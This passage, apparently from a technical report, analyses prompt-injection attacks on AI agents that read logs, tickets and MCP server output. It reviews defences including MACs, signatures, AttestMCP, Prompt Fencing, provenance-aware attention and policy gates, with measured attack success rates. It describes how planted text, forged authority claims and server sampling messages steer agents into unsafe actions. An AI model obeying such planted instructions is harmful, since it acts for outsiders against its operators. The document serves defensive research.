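If the engineers need the live web, the company can block all outside addresses except those on an approved list. SC Media reports that Tenet's free tool for coding agents blocks outside connections by default. Forkast calls this the tool's primary control, but notes that it limits the damage from an injection without preventing one. Information can also still leak through an approved site if strangers can read what the assistant sends there.

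The block can also fail. Tenet found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application that let a hostile document send data out even when the network restriction was on. Anthropic has patched it. An assistant that searches an internal copy needs no outside connection for its lookups, so the company can remove the web tool instead of relying on a filter to separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

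## Why unsigned labels and protocol fields cannot be trusted

The internet provider had to sort its sources into trusted and untrusted ones before it could estimate its leaks. Software often sorts sources by something attached to the data, such as a sender's name, a network address or a label that marks the text as a tool result. Before relying on such a mark, a team should ask what someone would need to produce it, because anyone who knows the format can pass a check that uses no secret.

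### A checksum and a MAC

A checksum is a short value that software computes from a message to detect accidental damage. Suppose each equipment record contains a link's number and its capacity, and the checksum is their sum. The record for link 7, with a capacity of 100, has a checksum of 107. If a fault on the line turns the 100 into 180, the recipient computes 187, which doesn't match the checksum, and discards the record. But someone who wants the link to look slow can change the capacity to 10 and the checksum to 17, and the record will pass the check.

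Real checksums detect damage far better than this one, but an attacker can still compute them because they need no secret. This is true even of SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. The recipient can use SHA-256 to detect tampering if they already have the correct hash from somewhere the attacker cannot write to, but if the hash travels with the message, the attacker can replace both.

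A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key, k, that the sender and recipient share. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) for the message m and sends both. The recipient repeats the calculation on the message that arrives and accepts it only if the result equals t. A common version is

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m)),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, a and b are published constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Everything here is public except k and perhaps the message. A forger who has seen thousands of valid messages and tags still has no practical way to compute the tag for a new message, and a guess at a 256-bit tag has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right.

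A MAC is useful for one field in the current version of MCP. A server sometimes needs the user's confirmation before it can finish a tool call. Instead of storing its progress, it can send its notes to the client, which returns them with the user's answer. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a request to delete three files, which the notes list in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse and rewrite. If a server trusted the returned notes without checking them, a faulty or hostile client could substitute files that the user never approved or has no right to delete. The server can prevent this by adding a MAC before it sends the notes and checking it when they return, using a key that it doesn't need to share.

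### What common protections prove

None of the common network protections below proves who wrote the text that a model reads.

| Protection | Does passing it require a secret? | What it proves | What an outsider may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | No | At most, that the sender could receive replies at that address | Use another machine that shares the address |
| Network segment | No | That the traffic came from a particular part of the network | Put text in a record that an internal machine later sends |
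| Sender's name in a message | No | Only what the sender chose to write | Write the same name |
| Delimiters around outside text | Only if they are unpredictable | Where the application placed the boundaries | Influence the model with text inside the boundaries |
| Role label | No | Which kind of message the application put the text in | Get text into a kind of message with more authority |
| TLS | Yes | Which server is at the other end, and that nobody altered the data on the way | Write the text before the server sends it |

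Many devices send logs over UDP, which requires no reply, so a sender can often put a false source address on a message. This is much harder over TCP, which requires both sides to exchange messages first. Even a genuine address identifies only a machine or a group of machines, not the person whose words they forward.

The network segment a message comes from is even weaker evidence that it can be trusted when a model reads logs. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent read the attacker's words in the company's own firewall records, so an agent that trusted anything from an internal system would have accepted them.

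Delimiters are markers that an application puts around outside text so that the model can tell where that text begins and ends. If the markers never change, an outsider can learn and imitate them. An application can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for each request, which outsiders can't know in advance. But the model still reads the text between the markers and may act on it. When Pandey and Bhujang labelled log fields as untrusted, their attacks succeeded less often, but some still worked.

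Role labels are reliable only if the application puts each piece of text in the right place. In Unit 42's travel assistant, Bedrock attached the system label to an outsider's words when it loaded the stored summary, so the label was misapplied without any outsider forging it.

TLS is the only protection in the table that always relies on a secret, and every deployment should use it, but it protects only the connection. In the slow-link example, the partner's technician typed his port description two years before the assistant opened a connection to read it, and TLS would have delivered his words unchanged. The protection also ends when the receiving software decrypts the message. If that software saves the text in a database, the next program to read it gets no proof of where it came from. In its security guidelines, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency makes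 the related criticism that MCP relies on TLS and has no built-in way to check that a message is intact.

### Names, hints and headers in MCP

Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers are supposed to include their names and versions in their messages. According to the protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports this information itself and the protocol does not verify it. It is meant for display, logging and debugging, and software should not use it for security decisions. For example, if a host accepts equipment records from any server called "inventory", a hostile server can supply them by using that name.

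Honest servers can cause confusion too. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns that server names may not be unique and that two servers may each offer a tool called "search". A host that combines tools should therefore add its own identifier. The address and credentials in the host's configuration identify the server more reliably than the name in its reply.

Servers can also attach hints to their tools, such as marking one as read-only. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server gives no hints, clients are meant to assume that the tool can change things, destroy data and reach outside systems. In practice, most clients trust a server because somebody installed it.

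Maloyan and Namiot examined 127 guides to installing MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed adding trust and sensitivity labels to the Model Context Protocol, and the proposal was still listed as a draft in spring 2026. An inventory server could use these labels to warn the host that a port description came from outside, but a malicious server could label hostile text as trusted. The host could not tell whether a label was accurate unless it had some other reason to trust the server.

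The July 2026 version of MCP adds another unsigned field. Requests sent over HTTP must now repeat the name of the operation and the tool in their headers, so that a gateway can route or authorise a request without reading its body. Servers reject any request whose headers and body disagree. Like the checksum, this check catches a mismatch, but a sender who writes both parts can make them agree. A gateway that makes decisions based on the tool name therefore also needs to verify the caller, and it depends on every server behind it to compare the headers with the body.

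### What *Breaking the Protocol* measured

Researchers have tried to measure how much these gaps matter. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, analysed the MCP specification of December 2024 and described three weaknesses in January 2026:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and the client has no authority against which to check the claims.
- In sampling, where a server asks the host's model to process some text, the server can give that text the "user" role. The model may then receive it in the same form as a message from the real user.
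- The specification sets no enforceable boundary between servers, so output from one can influence what the model does with another.

The paper's example of the first weakness shows a server declaring the sampling capability, but under the current specification the client declares it. A host can disable sampling by leaving out the declaration and rejecting any request that arrives anyway.

Maloyan and Namiot checked three host applications (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue). None visually distinguished a server's sampling text from the user's own messages.

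They then ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing tests of agents, and wrote 137 for features specific to MCP. Each agent called the same tools either directly or through MCP servers. Both set-ups used the same planted text and model instructions, with matched network delays. Some scenarios gave the attacker control of a whole server, which is more power than an outsider who can only fill in a text field would have.

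| Type of attack | Success with direct tool calls | Success through MCP | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that the model reads | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling requests | No equivalent | 67.2% | None |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

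The paper's summary gives the increase as 23% to 41%, which does not match these results. The smallest rise is 16.6 points, which is below that range, while the three relative increases are about 53%, 83% and 211%, all above it. A separate comparison with published benchmark scores puts the effect at 7 to 15 points.

The overall MCP figure is also hard to reconstruct. The reported direct-call figure, 26.4%, is the simple average of the three direct-call rates. The simple average for MCP is 53.7% without sampling and 57.1% with it, and neither matches the reported figure. The researchers do not explain how they combined the MCP results. If they included sampling, the MCP total contains an especially successful attack that has no equivalent in the baseline. The individual rows are therefore safer to use than the overall doubling.

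In the sampling tests, the attack success rate ranged from 58.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% on Llama 3.1 70B. The attacks extracted sensitive parts of the context in 42.1% of cases on Claude, 53.8% on GPT-4o and 61.2% on Llama. Their effects persisted into later sessions in 31.7% to 44.6% of cases. All three models date from 2024, and current models may resist the attacks better. The results show that a server's text could pass for a user's in the systems tested, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to a company's own risk.

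Attacks succeeded more often when there were more servers. The success rate was 47.8% when the hostile server was the only one, and 78.3% when it was one of five. In the five-server tests, the attack spread to the operation of other servers in 72.4% of cases.

When the researchers blocked all data flow between servers, cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 94.2% to 61.8%. When users were asked to approve each flow instead, the attack figure was 31.7% and the agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. The assistant in the slow-link example could not have worked under the full block, because it had to combine traffic figures from one server with a port description from another. It would have worked with user approval, but the researchers assumed that people read every request carefully, and tired engineers often don't.

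### What the July 2026 specification changed

The current specification is the version of 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. Compared with the weaknesses that Maloyan and Namiot described, the position is now as follows:

| Gap | Current specification | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| A server could send the client a request out of nowhere | It may do so only while handling a request from the client | Yes |
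| A server's sampling text can carry the "user" role | Still allowed, although the maintainers have deprecated sampling | Only where the host has sampling off |
| Servers declare their own names and capabilities | They still do, with a warning not to base security decisions on names | No |
| One server's output can influence the use of another | The host must control this | No |
| Messages have no MAC or signature | They still have none | No |

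The first change helps because every server request now follows something the user or agent started. But a hostile server only has to wait until the agent next calls one of its tools.

Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to review and reject each sampling request. The protocol has only two roles for sampling messages, "user" and "assistant", and it puts tool results under "user". For the model to distinguish a user's words from a tool's output, the host has to check the content type and translate it into the labels the model was trained on.

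Model Context Protocol (2026) also lists new rules that stop a client from confusing one login service with another or reusing credentials between them. The new version removes session identifiers, which NSA had warned an attacker could steal to impersonate a client. These changes help to establish who may connect, but they do not show who wrote a port description that arrives over a properly authorised connection.

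In May 2026, the NSA recommended that developers sign MCP messages themselves and include an expiry time and protection against replay, in which an attacker resends an old message whose tag is still valid. The July list of changes includes no such feature. A draft extension for transferring files includes an optional SHA-256 hash of each file, according to Model Context Protocol. The hash can show that a file arrived as the client described it, but the client writes both the description and the hash, so the hash is a checksum in the sense used above. Maloyan and Namiot's proposal, AttestMCP, would add message authentication to the protocol.

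### Is the host application to blame?

Defenders of MCP can reply that these are faults of host applications. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and controlling what passes between servers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, also describes the host as the point where policy takes effect. According to the protocol's documentation, as quoted by the NSA, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

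For sampling and isolation, this reply is largely right. The host can identify the connection each message came through, whatever name the server reports. It could label every sampling request with its source server, or keep two servers' data apart, without any change to the protocol. Some of the measurements also support the reply. A model never receives MCP's messages directly, because the host turns them into context first. If the planted text and instructions were identical in both set-ups, something in how the software presented them must have made the MCP agents easier to attack. Maloyan and Namiot do not identify the cause, so their experiment cannot show that the protocol alone made the difference.

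They answer that the specification lets hosts get this wrong because it permits a server to use the "user" role without requiring hosts to show where the text came from. None of the three hosts they checked showed the source. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in how clients handle tool descriptions. When most implementations omit the same safeguard, it is reasonable for the standard to require it. MCP's maintainers have done this once already. Earlier versions only recommended that servers send their requests while handling one from the client, and the July version made it compulsory.

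A host can't establish authorship on its own. It can record that a port description came from the inventory server, but it can't determine that a technician at another company typed it unless the server passes that information on in a form the host can check. MCP has no standard field for this. A company could agree on a private format with its suppliers, but an off-the-shelf host would ignore it.

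A company deploying MCP this year can't wait for the debate to be settled, but it can turn sampling off, limit which servers share a session, and test how its host labels the servers' output. For records written by outsiders, it has to assume that the host cannot identify who wrote them.

### Training models to respect role labels

Even correct labels help only if the model treats messages differently according to their labels. Developers train models to do this on conversations in which messages with different labels conflict, rewarding answers that follow the message with more authority. OpenAI calls this order of authority the instruction hierarchy. It places the developer above the user and the user above tool output.

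Meta-SecAlign, a family of open models from researchers at Meta, similarly gives untrusted data a separate role. Each training example contains a user's request, data with a planted instruction, and two possible answers. One answer carries out only the request, and the other obeys the planted instruction. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. After many such examples, the model tends to ignore commands in the untrusted role, including ones it has not seen before.

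This kind of training probably explains part of the resistance seen in recent tests. OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training in 2024 in GPT-4o-mini, the model that resisted Pandey and Bhujang's direct commands. However, their test did not isolate the training's effect, and the same model often accepted false claims of authority.

Training also protects a model more than a written rule does. When Maloyan and Namiot added an instruction not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. The model weighs such a rule against the attacker's text, whereas training changes how it weighs all the text in its context.

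But training still only gives the model a preference, by adjusting the probability of each answer across the examples that the developers chose. The model can still give the disobedient answer, and nobody can test every wording that an attacker might try. Rewording a forged message does not help it pass a MAC check, because ordinary code computes the correct tag and rejects the message if the attached tag differs.

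The training also teaches the model to rely on labels that may be wrong. If a host passes on a server's sampling text as a user message, a model that follows the hierarchy should give that text the user's authority. It should likewise give system authority to hostile text that enters the system instructions through a stored memory. In these cases, better training could make the attack more likely to succeed.

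Users and developers can also delegate authority to outside text, as the user did in Andrews's test by asking Claude to follow a site's instructions. A network assistant told to apply whatever fix a supplier's ticket recommends would be doing its job correctly if it followed an instruction in the ticket. The label would show that the text came from a tool, but the assistant could not confirm from the label or its training that the supplier had written it.

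## Adding signatures, and what they leave unsolved

If a supplier signed its recommended fixes, a network assistant's software could confirm that the supplier wrote them. A digital signature is a tag made with the writer's private key, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Signatures stop outsiders from posing as a trusted source, but a trusted source can still pass on hostile text. The published tests also rarely show how much the signatures contributed to the results.

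### What the sender signs and where software checks it

A MAC gives similar protection, but anyone who can check a MAC also holds the key needed to make one. That is acceptable when one server sends messages to one host, but if ten programs read a log, any of them could forge an entry. With signatures, all ten can check the entries but only the logging device can sign them.

Signing the text alone would not stop an attacker from replaying an old message. The sender therefore signs the text together with its origin, the time and a nonce, which is a number that the sender never reuses:

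σ = Sign(private key, origin ‖ time ‖ nonce ‖ text)

Before the text enters the model's context, ordinary code checks it in four steps:

1. Look up the public key on file for the claimed origin, and reject the message if there is none.
2. Check σ, which fails if someone without the private key made it or if any of the four signed parts has changed.
3. Compare the time with the local clock, and reject the message if it is too old.
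4. Reject the message if an earlier one had the same nonce.

The age limit keeps the list of nonces short, because the software can forget any nonce whose message would now be too old anyway.

Stored records need a different rule because a short age limit would reject records that are old but still correct, such as the two-year-old port description in the slow-link example. The inventory server can sign each reply with the current time, while the technician signs the description with a version number. The host can then detect when someone has restored an older description, provided it can check which version is current.

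### Which part of AttestMCP did the work?

AttestMCP, Maloyan and Namiot's proposed extension to MCP, combines cryptography with other controls. An outside authority signs a certificate listing each server's capabilities, so a server's own declaration is no longer enough. Each message carries a MAC, the server's identity, a timestamp and a nonce. The client rejects messages more than 30 seconds old and remembers 1,000 nonces per server. Sampling requests carry a tag naming the server that sent them, and the user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

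Maloyan and Namiot repeated their attack scenarios with the extension in place:

| Type of attack | Success through MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that the model reads | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing the use of another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to check a certificate for the first time, and 2.4 milliseconds after that. A language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, so speed is not a serious objection.

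The MAC probably contributed little, however. In this threat model, the attacker either controls a server or plants text in data that a server retrieves. A compromised server holds its own key, so it can put a correct MAC on hostile text. An honest server that retrieves a poisoned page will also put a correct MAC on it. The MAC protects against someone who forges, alters or replays messages on their way to the client, and the threat model includes no such attacker.

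Maloyan and Namiot did not test the parts of AttestMCP separately. They credit isolation and origin tags for the large falls in cross-server and sampling attacks. This is plausible, because the tags let the host tell a server's text from the user's. The fall from 47.8% to 18.4% for instructions in data is harder to explain. Requests for the user's approval may have blocked the model's next actions, but they do not show this. Maloyan and Namiot accept that most of the remaining attacks arrive in content that a server retrieved legitimately, and that no protocol can solve this problem.

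The 8.7% rate for cross-server attacks is also hard to interpret, because the final results do not specify how AttestMCP was set to handle data flow between servers. The isolation test gave the same rate for a full block on that flow, but 31.7% for user approval, which the paper describes as the default. If the final test used the full block, the protection also prevented agents from completing about a third of the tasks they otherwise could. If it used the default, some other part of AttestMCP must have lowered the rate to exactly the figure for the full block.

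A company using the default should therefore expect a rate closer to 31.7%. Substituting that figure raises the simple average of the four AttestMCP rates from about 13% to about 19%. Even that average may be optimistic, because Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who adapted to the defence.

### Signing tool definitions and approved servers

Integrity checks are more clearly useful for tool descriptions, because a company can review a description once and then watch for changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who compromises a server weeks after a security team has approved it and rewrites one of its tool descriptions. MCP has no built-in way for the client to detect the change.

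A host can close much of this gap without keys. When it reviews a description, it can store a SHA-256 hash of the text where the server can't access it, then compare the hash whenever the server sends the description again. A publisher's signature adds evidence of who made a change, which helps when legitimate updates are frequent. But an old version's signature stays valid even after the publisher has fixed a flaw in that version, so the host also needs to check the version number.

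*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing both tool definitions and individual messages, with a nonce and a timestamp on each message. The proposal wraps existing MCP messages, so the core protocol would not have to change. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and the current version expires in February 2027.

Signatures can also control which servers a host uses. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system in which a server publishes a signed statement of the most sensitive data it may handle. The host checks the statement before calling any tool and then allows only tools on a list for that server. Metere, whose company Enclawed sells the system, acknowledges that it does not inspect the content an approved server sends. It would therefore have let the technician's port description through unchecked.

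### Prompt Fencing and its 300 attacks

AttestMCP protects messages between programs. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) puts signatures inside the prompt. The application wraps each segment in tags that give its type, source and trust rating, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", then signs the segment and its tags together. A gateway, which is ordinary software in front of the model, checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is invalid.

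Peh tested the system in October 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated restaurant reviews, half of which contained a planted instruction to return a particular score. Without fencing, the attack succeeded in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini, or 260 of 300 in total. With fencing, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. Making and checking the signatures added about 2.2 milliseconds per request.

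The signatures cannot explain this result. The planted instructions were inside segments that the application had correctly signed and rated "untrusted", so the gateway let them through. The models' behaviour changed because of written rules, added to the prompt, that told them never to follow commands in untrusted segments. Peh did not test the same tags and rules without signatures, but a model would have received almost the same text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two capable models could use clear labels to resist one simple style of attack. It is also a best case, since Pandey and Bhujang's labels on log fields helped an older model much less against more varied attacks.

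The signatures do matter if an attacker writes fake tags to make hostile text look trusted. Peh tried this once, and the gateway rejected the prompt because the fake segment had no valid signature. One trial is enough because the outcome depends on arithmetic, not on how a model interprets the text. In a log monitor, though, rejecting the whole prompt would also discard every genuine entry in it, so it would be better to set aside the failed segment and alert an analyst.

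Two parts of the design need more work before a company relies on it. The timestamp is optional and there is no nonce, so a valid signature does not show that a segment is new. The application also chooses the trust rating, so an application that put an outsider's words in the wrong place, as Unit 42's travel assistant did, would sign them as trusted.

### Signing the history of a request

An agent often turns one request into many smaller ones. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign each of these derived requests along with a reference to its parent and to the user's original request. Each one also carries a policy, which is a list of what it may and may not do. A derived request may do only what its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow:

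allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

Prohibitions add up in the same way, so anything the original request forbids stays forbidden at every later step. If an engineer's request allows the assistant only to read traffic data, no chain of derived requests can permit it to restart a port. This follows from set theory and holds even if planted text has fooled the model. The protection depends on somebody having written the right policy, which Rajagopalan and Rao call their biggest limitation.

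They protect the agent's memory with a hash chain. After each step, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature of the request ‖ result).

Each hash includes the one before, so changing an earlier step would change every later hash. This reveals tampering with the record, but the chain includes the result of every tool call, even a poisoned web page returned by an authorised tool.

Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends. The paper reports 100% detection and no false alarms across six categories of attack, but it gives only one representative example per category and leaves the full evaluation for a later appendix. A buyer cannot judge the 100% figure without the number of trials or the test cases. One category consists of requests that drift away from the user's intention. One table lists the protection against these requests as cryptographic, but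 another lists the check that compares intentions as advisory. That check can use a language model, so it cannot prove that a request matches the user's intention.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) relies on the model much more openly. The framework, which has contributors from companies including Google, Meta and Amazon Web Services, adds boundary tags, security rules and an integrity hash to the prompt. The model is supposed to use the rules to recognise and reject attacks. The paper describes computing the hash from the request's origin, content and metadata but mentions no secret key, so the hash may be only a checksum.

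In one example from the paper, which closely matches a network deployment, a hostile log entry reaches a monitoring agent, which passes the instruction to agents that can change systems. The framework's most dependable protection is the behaviour certificate, a list of permitted files, tools and commands that code enforces outside the model. An agent with read-only access to logs could not change a system even if it obeyed the entry, but it could still mislead another agent. Neelou and colleagues report no measurements, and they acknowledge that small models may not reason well enough to apply the written rules.

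### Building the source of text into the model

Written rules compete with everything else in the context. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) change the model itself so that each token's source directly affects how the model processes it. The application gives every token one of four labels: operator, model, user or other trusted source, and untrusted source.

A language model decides how much one token should draw on another by computing a score for each pair, in a process called attention. Zhang and colleagues add a term to this score that depends on the two labels:

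score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(label of i, label of j)

The first part is the ordinary attention score, which depends on the tokens' content. B starts as a large negative number when a user or model token attends to an untrusted one, and as zero otherwise. Training then adjusts it. Attention weights are exponential in the score, so a large negative B leaves untrusted text with almost no influence.

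The researchers added this mechanism to several open models and trained them to use it. On three sets of attacks not seen in training, attacks succeeded at most 0.03% of the time against each of the three larger models. Ordinary training on the same data was less reliable, with success rates as high as 17.8% on Mistral-7B. When the researchers removed the B term from the trained models, success rates on the three sets rose to between 12% and 98%. This test, of a kind AttestMCP lacked, shows that the B term was responsible for the low rates.

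Attackers with full access to the model's internal values got past the defence less than 2% of the time. But all the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a company that uses a commercial model through an online service cannot alter the model's attention mechanism.

The mechanism also suppresses legitimate data. If the application labelled the port description in the slow-link example as untrusted, the model would ignore the sentence it needed for the diagnosis. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers labelled only the planted instruction in each training example as untrusted and left the surrounding document in the trusted group. A real application has no way to locate a planted instruction, so it would have to label the whole document as untrusted. Zhang and colleagues checked that the models stayed useful on 805 general requests, but these do not test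 work that depends on untrusted documents. The labels are also unsigned, so the defence relies on the application to assign them correctly.

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) uses labels outside the model instead. It treats any text that a tool recovers from a concealed form, such as a message hidden in an image, as untrusted. A MAC protects the record of where the text came from, and code uses that record to stop the text from triggering critical actions. Less information is lost because the model can still read the text, but the model can repeat the text's false statements in an answer.

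### Checking that radio software has not changed

Open RAN requires a signature on the software package for an xApp, an application in the faster radio controller. This signature protects the package only until the operator installs it. According to *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026), the specifications note that an attacker could alter an application after installation but define no way to check it while it runs.

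The researchers, who work mainly at the University of Surrey and Nokia, built such a check. The controller sends the xApp a value called a seed. A small program inside the xApp computes a hash of its executable code and the seed, and returns the result. The controller makes the same calculation with a trusted copy of the code and compares the results. Because each check uses a new seed, the xApp cannot reuse an old answer. The exchange took under 40 milliseconds for an xApp of about 10 megabytes with each of the four hash functions tested. The researchers have not yet tested the check with many xApps at once or on a heavily loaded network.

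The check detected changed or added code. It did not detect changes elsewhere in the xApp's memory, because the researchers excluded areas that the program legitimately rewrites as it runs. Prompts and telemetry would normally be in those areas. An xApp that fed a planted sentence to a language model would therefore pass, because its code would still match what the operator had approved. Attestation complements a prompt filter such as PromptGuard, which inspects the text rather than the program.

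### A genuine log entry that quotes a stranger

Suppose a company's firewall signs every log entry. A stranger sends a request whose address contains a sentence claiming that the security team has approved the sender and asking for the block to be lifted. The firewall blocks the request and records it in a signed entry. An assistant later reads the entry while investigating an alert.

The signature is valid, the time is recent and the nonce is new. The entry passes every check, but the checks establish something different about each field:

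| Field | Who chose the content | What the valid signature establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | The firewall | The firewall recorded the event under that number and time |
| Source address | The sender's equipment or network | The firewall saw that address on the request |
| Action: blocked | The firewall | The firewall recorded that it had blocked the request |
| Requested address, including the sentence | The stranger | The request contained those words |

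This protection is still useful. The stranger cannot forge an entry recording that the firewall allowed the request. Someone who breaks into the log store cannot edit an entry without invalidating its signature, and deleting one leaves a gap in the numbering. But the signature is not evidence that the security team approved anything, and it gives the stranger no authority over the assistant. If the application treats signed entries as trusted, the sentence will be more persuasive than it would have been in an unsigned log.

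The designs above would not solve this by themselves. Under AttestMCP, the message from the log server would carry a correct MAC. With Prompt Fencing, the application would have to choose one rating for the whole entry, even though the firewall wrote some of it and a stranger wrote the rest. The same problem would arise with a provenance-aware model. If the application labelled the whole entry as untrusted, the model would also ignore the firewall's record that it had blocked the request.

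The firewall can help by putting its own findings and any outside text in separate fields before signing them. It can identify which words came from outside, whereas later software can only infer this. The application can then give the model the findings as data and either mark the outside text as a quotation or, more safely, replace it with a reference number.

Approvals should be in separate records that the security team signs with its own key. When the assistant proposes lifting a block, code can check those records for a matching approval, so the stranger's sentence won't count as one, however well it is written.

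The same problem arises in purchasing. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that a merchant's text could steer an agent's choice while every signature on the purchase remained valid.

### Managing keys and withdrawing them

A signature is only as reliable as the protection of the private key. An attacker who takes over the firewall can sign false entries, and one who copies the key can continue signing them from another machine. A hardware security module, which signs without releasing the key, prevents copying, but the attacker can still request signatures while in control of the firewall.

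Using separate keys limits the damage if one is misused. Peh used one key for the whole experiment but recommends different keys for different levels of trust, so that the program that labels public uploads cannot sign developer instructions. He suggests replacing these working keys every 30 to 90 days. The gateway must accept both the old and new public keys during each change, and a company that signs its logs must keep the old public keys as long as the logs. Metere similarly sets a maximum sensitivity level that each key can approve.

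When a company discovers that a key has been stolen, it has to revoke the key by telling every program that checks signatures to stop accepting it. Maloyan and Namiot propose that the authorities behind AttestMCP revoke keys within four hours in an emergency and 24 hours otherwise. A stolen key would keep working until then. Metere's system rejects expired keys, but he leaves revoking individual server statements for future work.

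Revoking a key also leaves doubt about entries dated before the revocation. Whoever holds the key chooses the time in the signature, so a thief could backdate a new entry. The company can detect this if a separate system records when each entry arrived.

### When only some messages have signatures

In a downgrade attack, an attacker removes the signature to make a message look as if it came from an older system that never signed anything. AttestMCP's client records that a server has presented valid credentials and warns the user if they are missing later. The client has no such record on first contact, so it gives no warning when a user installs a malicious server that has never supported signatures.

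The protection also depends on how the client treats unsigned servers. AttestMCP can accept them with a warning, ask the user to confirm each one, or reject them. During the move to the new system, it accepts them by default. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to keep that setting if most servers remain unsigned, which would cancel the security benefit. Metere's software likewise has one version that only warns and another that blocks.

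Adoption is likely to be slow. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with MCP's existing login rules. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 specification requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access, not for signing text. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the protocol's priorities, so the standard's support for signatures may improve.

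A company can start by making its own firewalls and routers sign their logs, then configuring the log collector to reject unsigned entries that claim to come from them. Rejecting these entries is better than showing a warning, because nobody is there to see a warning when a model reads logs overnight. Partner firms and older devices will still send unsigned text, and the company should give that text no more authority than text from a stranger.

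## Checking authority before an action runs

Treating a text as having no authority does little good if the application then runs any action the model requests after reading it. The application therefore needs a policy gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each proposed action against trusted records to decide whether it may run. Planted text may still change what the model proposes, but the gate never reads that text, and the attacker can't write to the gate's records.

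Network operators already keep many of these records. Before an engineer reconfigures a router, a change-management system usually holds an approved request that lists the device, the new configuration and the permitted hours for the work. When a model proposes the same change, a gate can look up that request.

### The same attacks under seven set-ups

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy gate with five other defences and with no defence. In each scenario, an operator gives the model a task, such as investigating packet loss, along with a ticket, alert, log excerpt or chat message. The model then proposes one tool call. All six tools are simulated. Three read telemetry, logs and runbooks (written procedures for staff). The others look up the internal network layout, open an incident ticket and change a device's configuration.

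The benchmark has 130 scenarios: 40 ordinary tasks, 80 attacks and 10 configuration changes with genuine approval. Half of the attacks are crude commands, such as an order to ignore policy. The other half make false claims of authority, for example that a manager has approved a change or that a supplier urgently requires it. Testing three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on every attack gave 240 attack instances. The table gives the share that ended in an unsafe action.

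| Set-up | Crude commands | False claims of authority | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% |
| Safety instructions | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% |
| Safety instructions repeated after the outside text | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% |
| Delimiters around the outside text | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% |
| Second call to the same model, as a judge | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% |
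| Blanket block on configuration changes | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

False claims probably worked better because they look like what a ticket normally contains, whereas an order to ignore policy openly conflicts with the operator's task. The safety instructions required verified approval for a configuration change, and a false approval appears to meet that condition. The figures fit this explanation, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. False claims succeeded 1.4 times as often as crude commands with no defence and 3.4 times as often with delimiters, so the delimiters were much better at stopping the crude commands. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar difference in tests of log analysis.

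The judge received the task and the proposed call but not the outsider's text, so the text could not influence it directly. It also had no access to the approval records, so it could not check whether a change was legitimate. Qwen accounted for 23 of the 24 unsafe actions that the judge allowed. Delimiters also gave uneven protection, with unsafe actions in 48.75% of attacks on Qwen but only 1.25% on Llama. A company that changes its model therefore can't assume that a prompt-based defence will keep working. All three models are small and now old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

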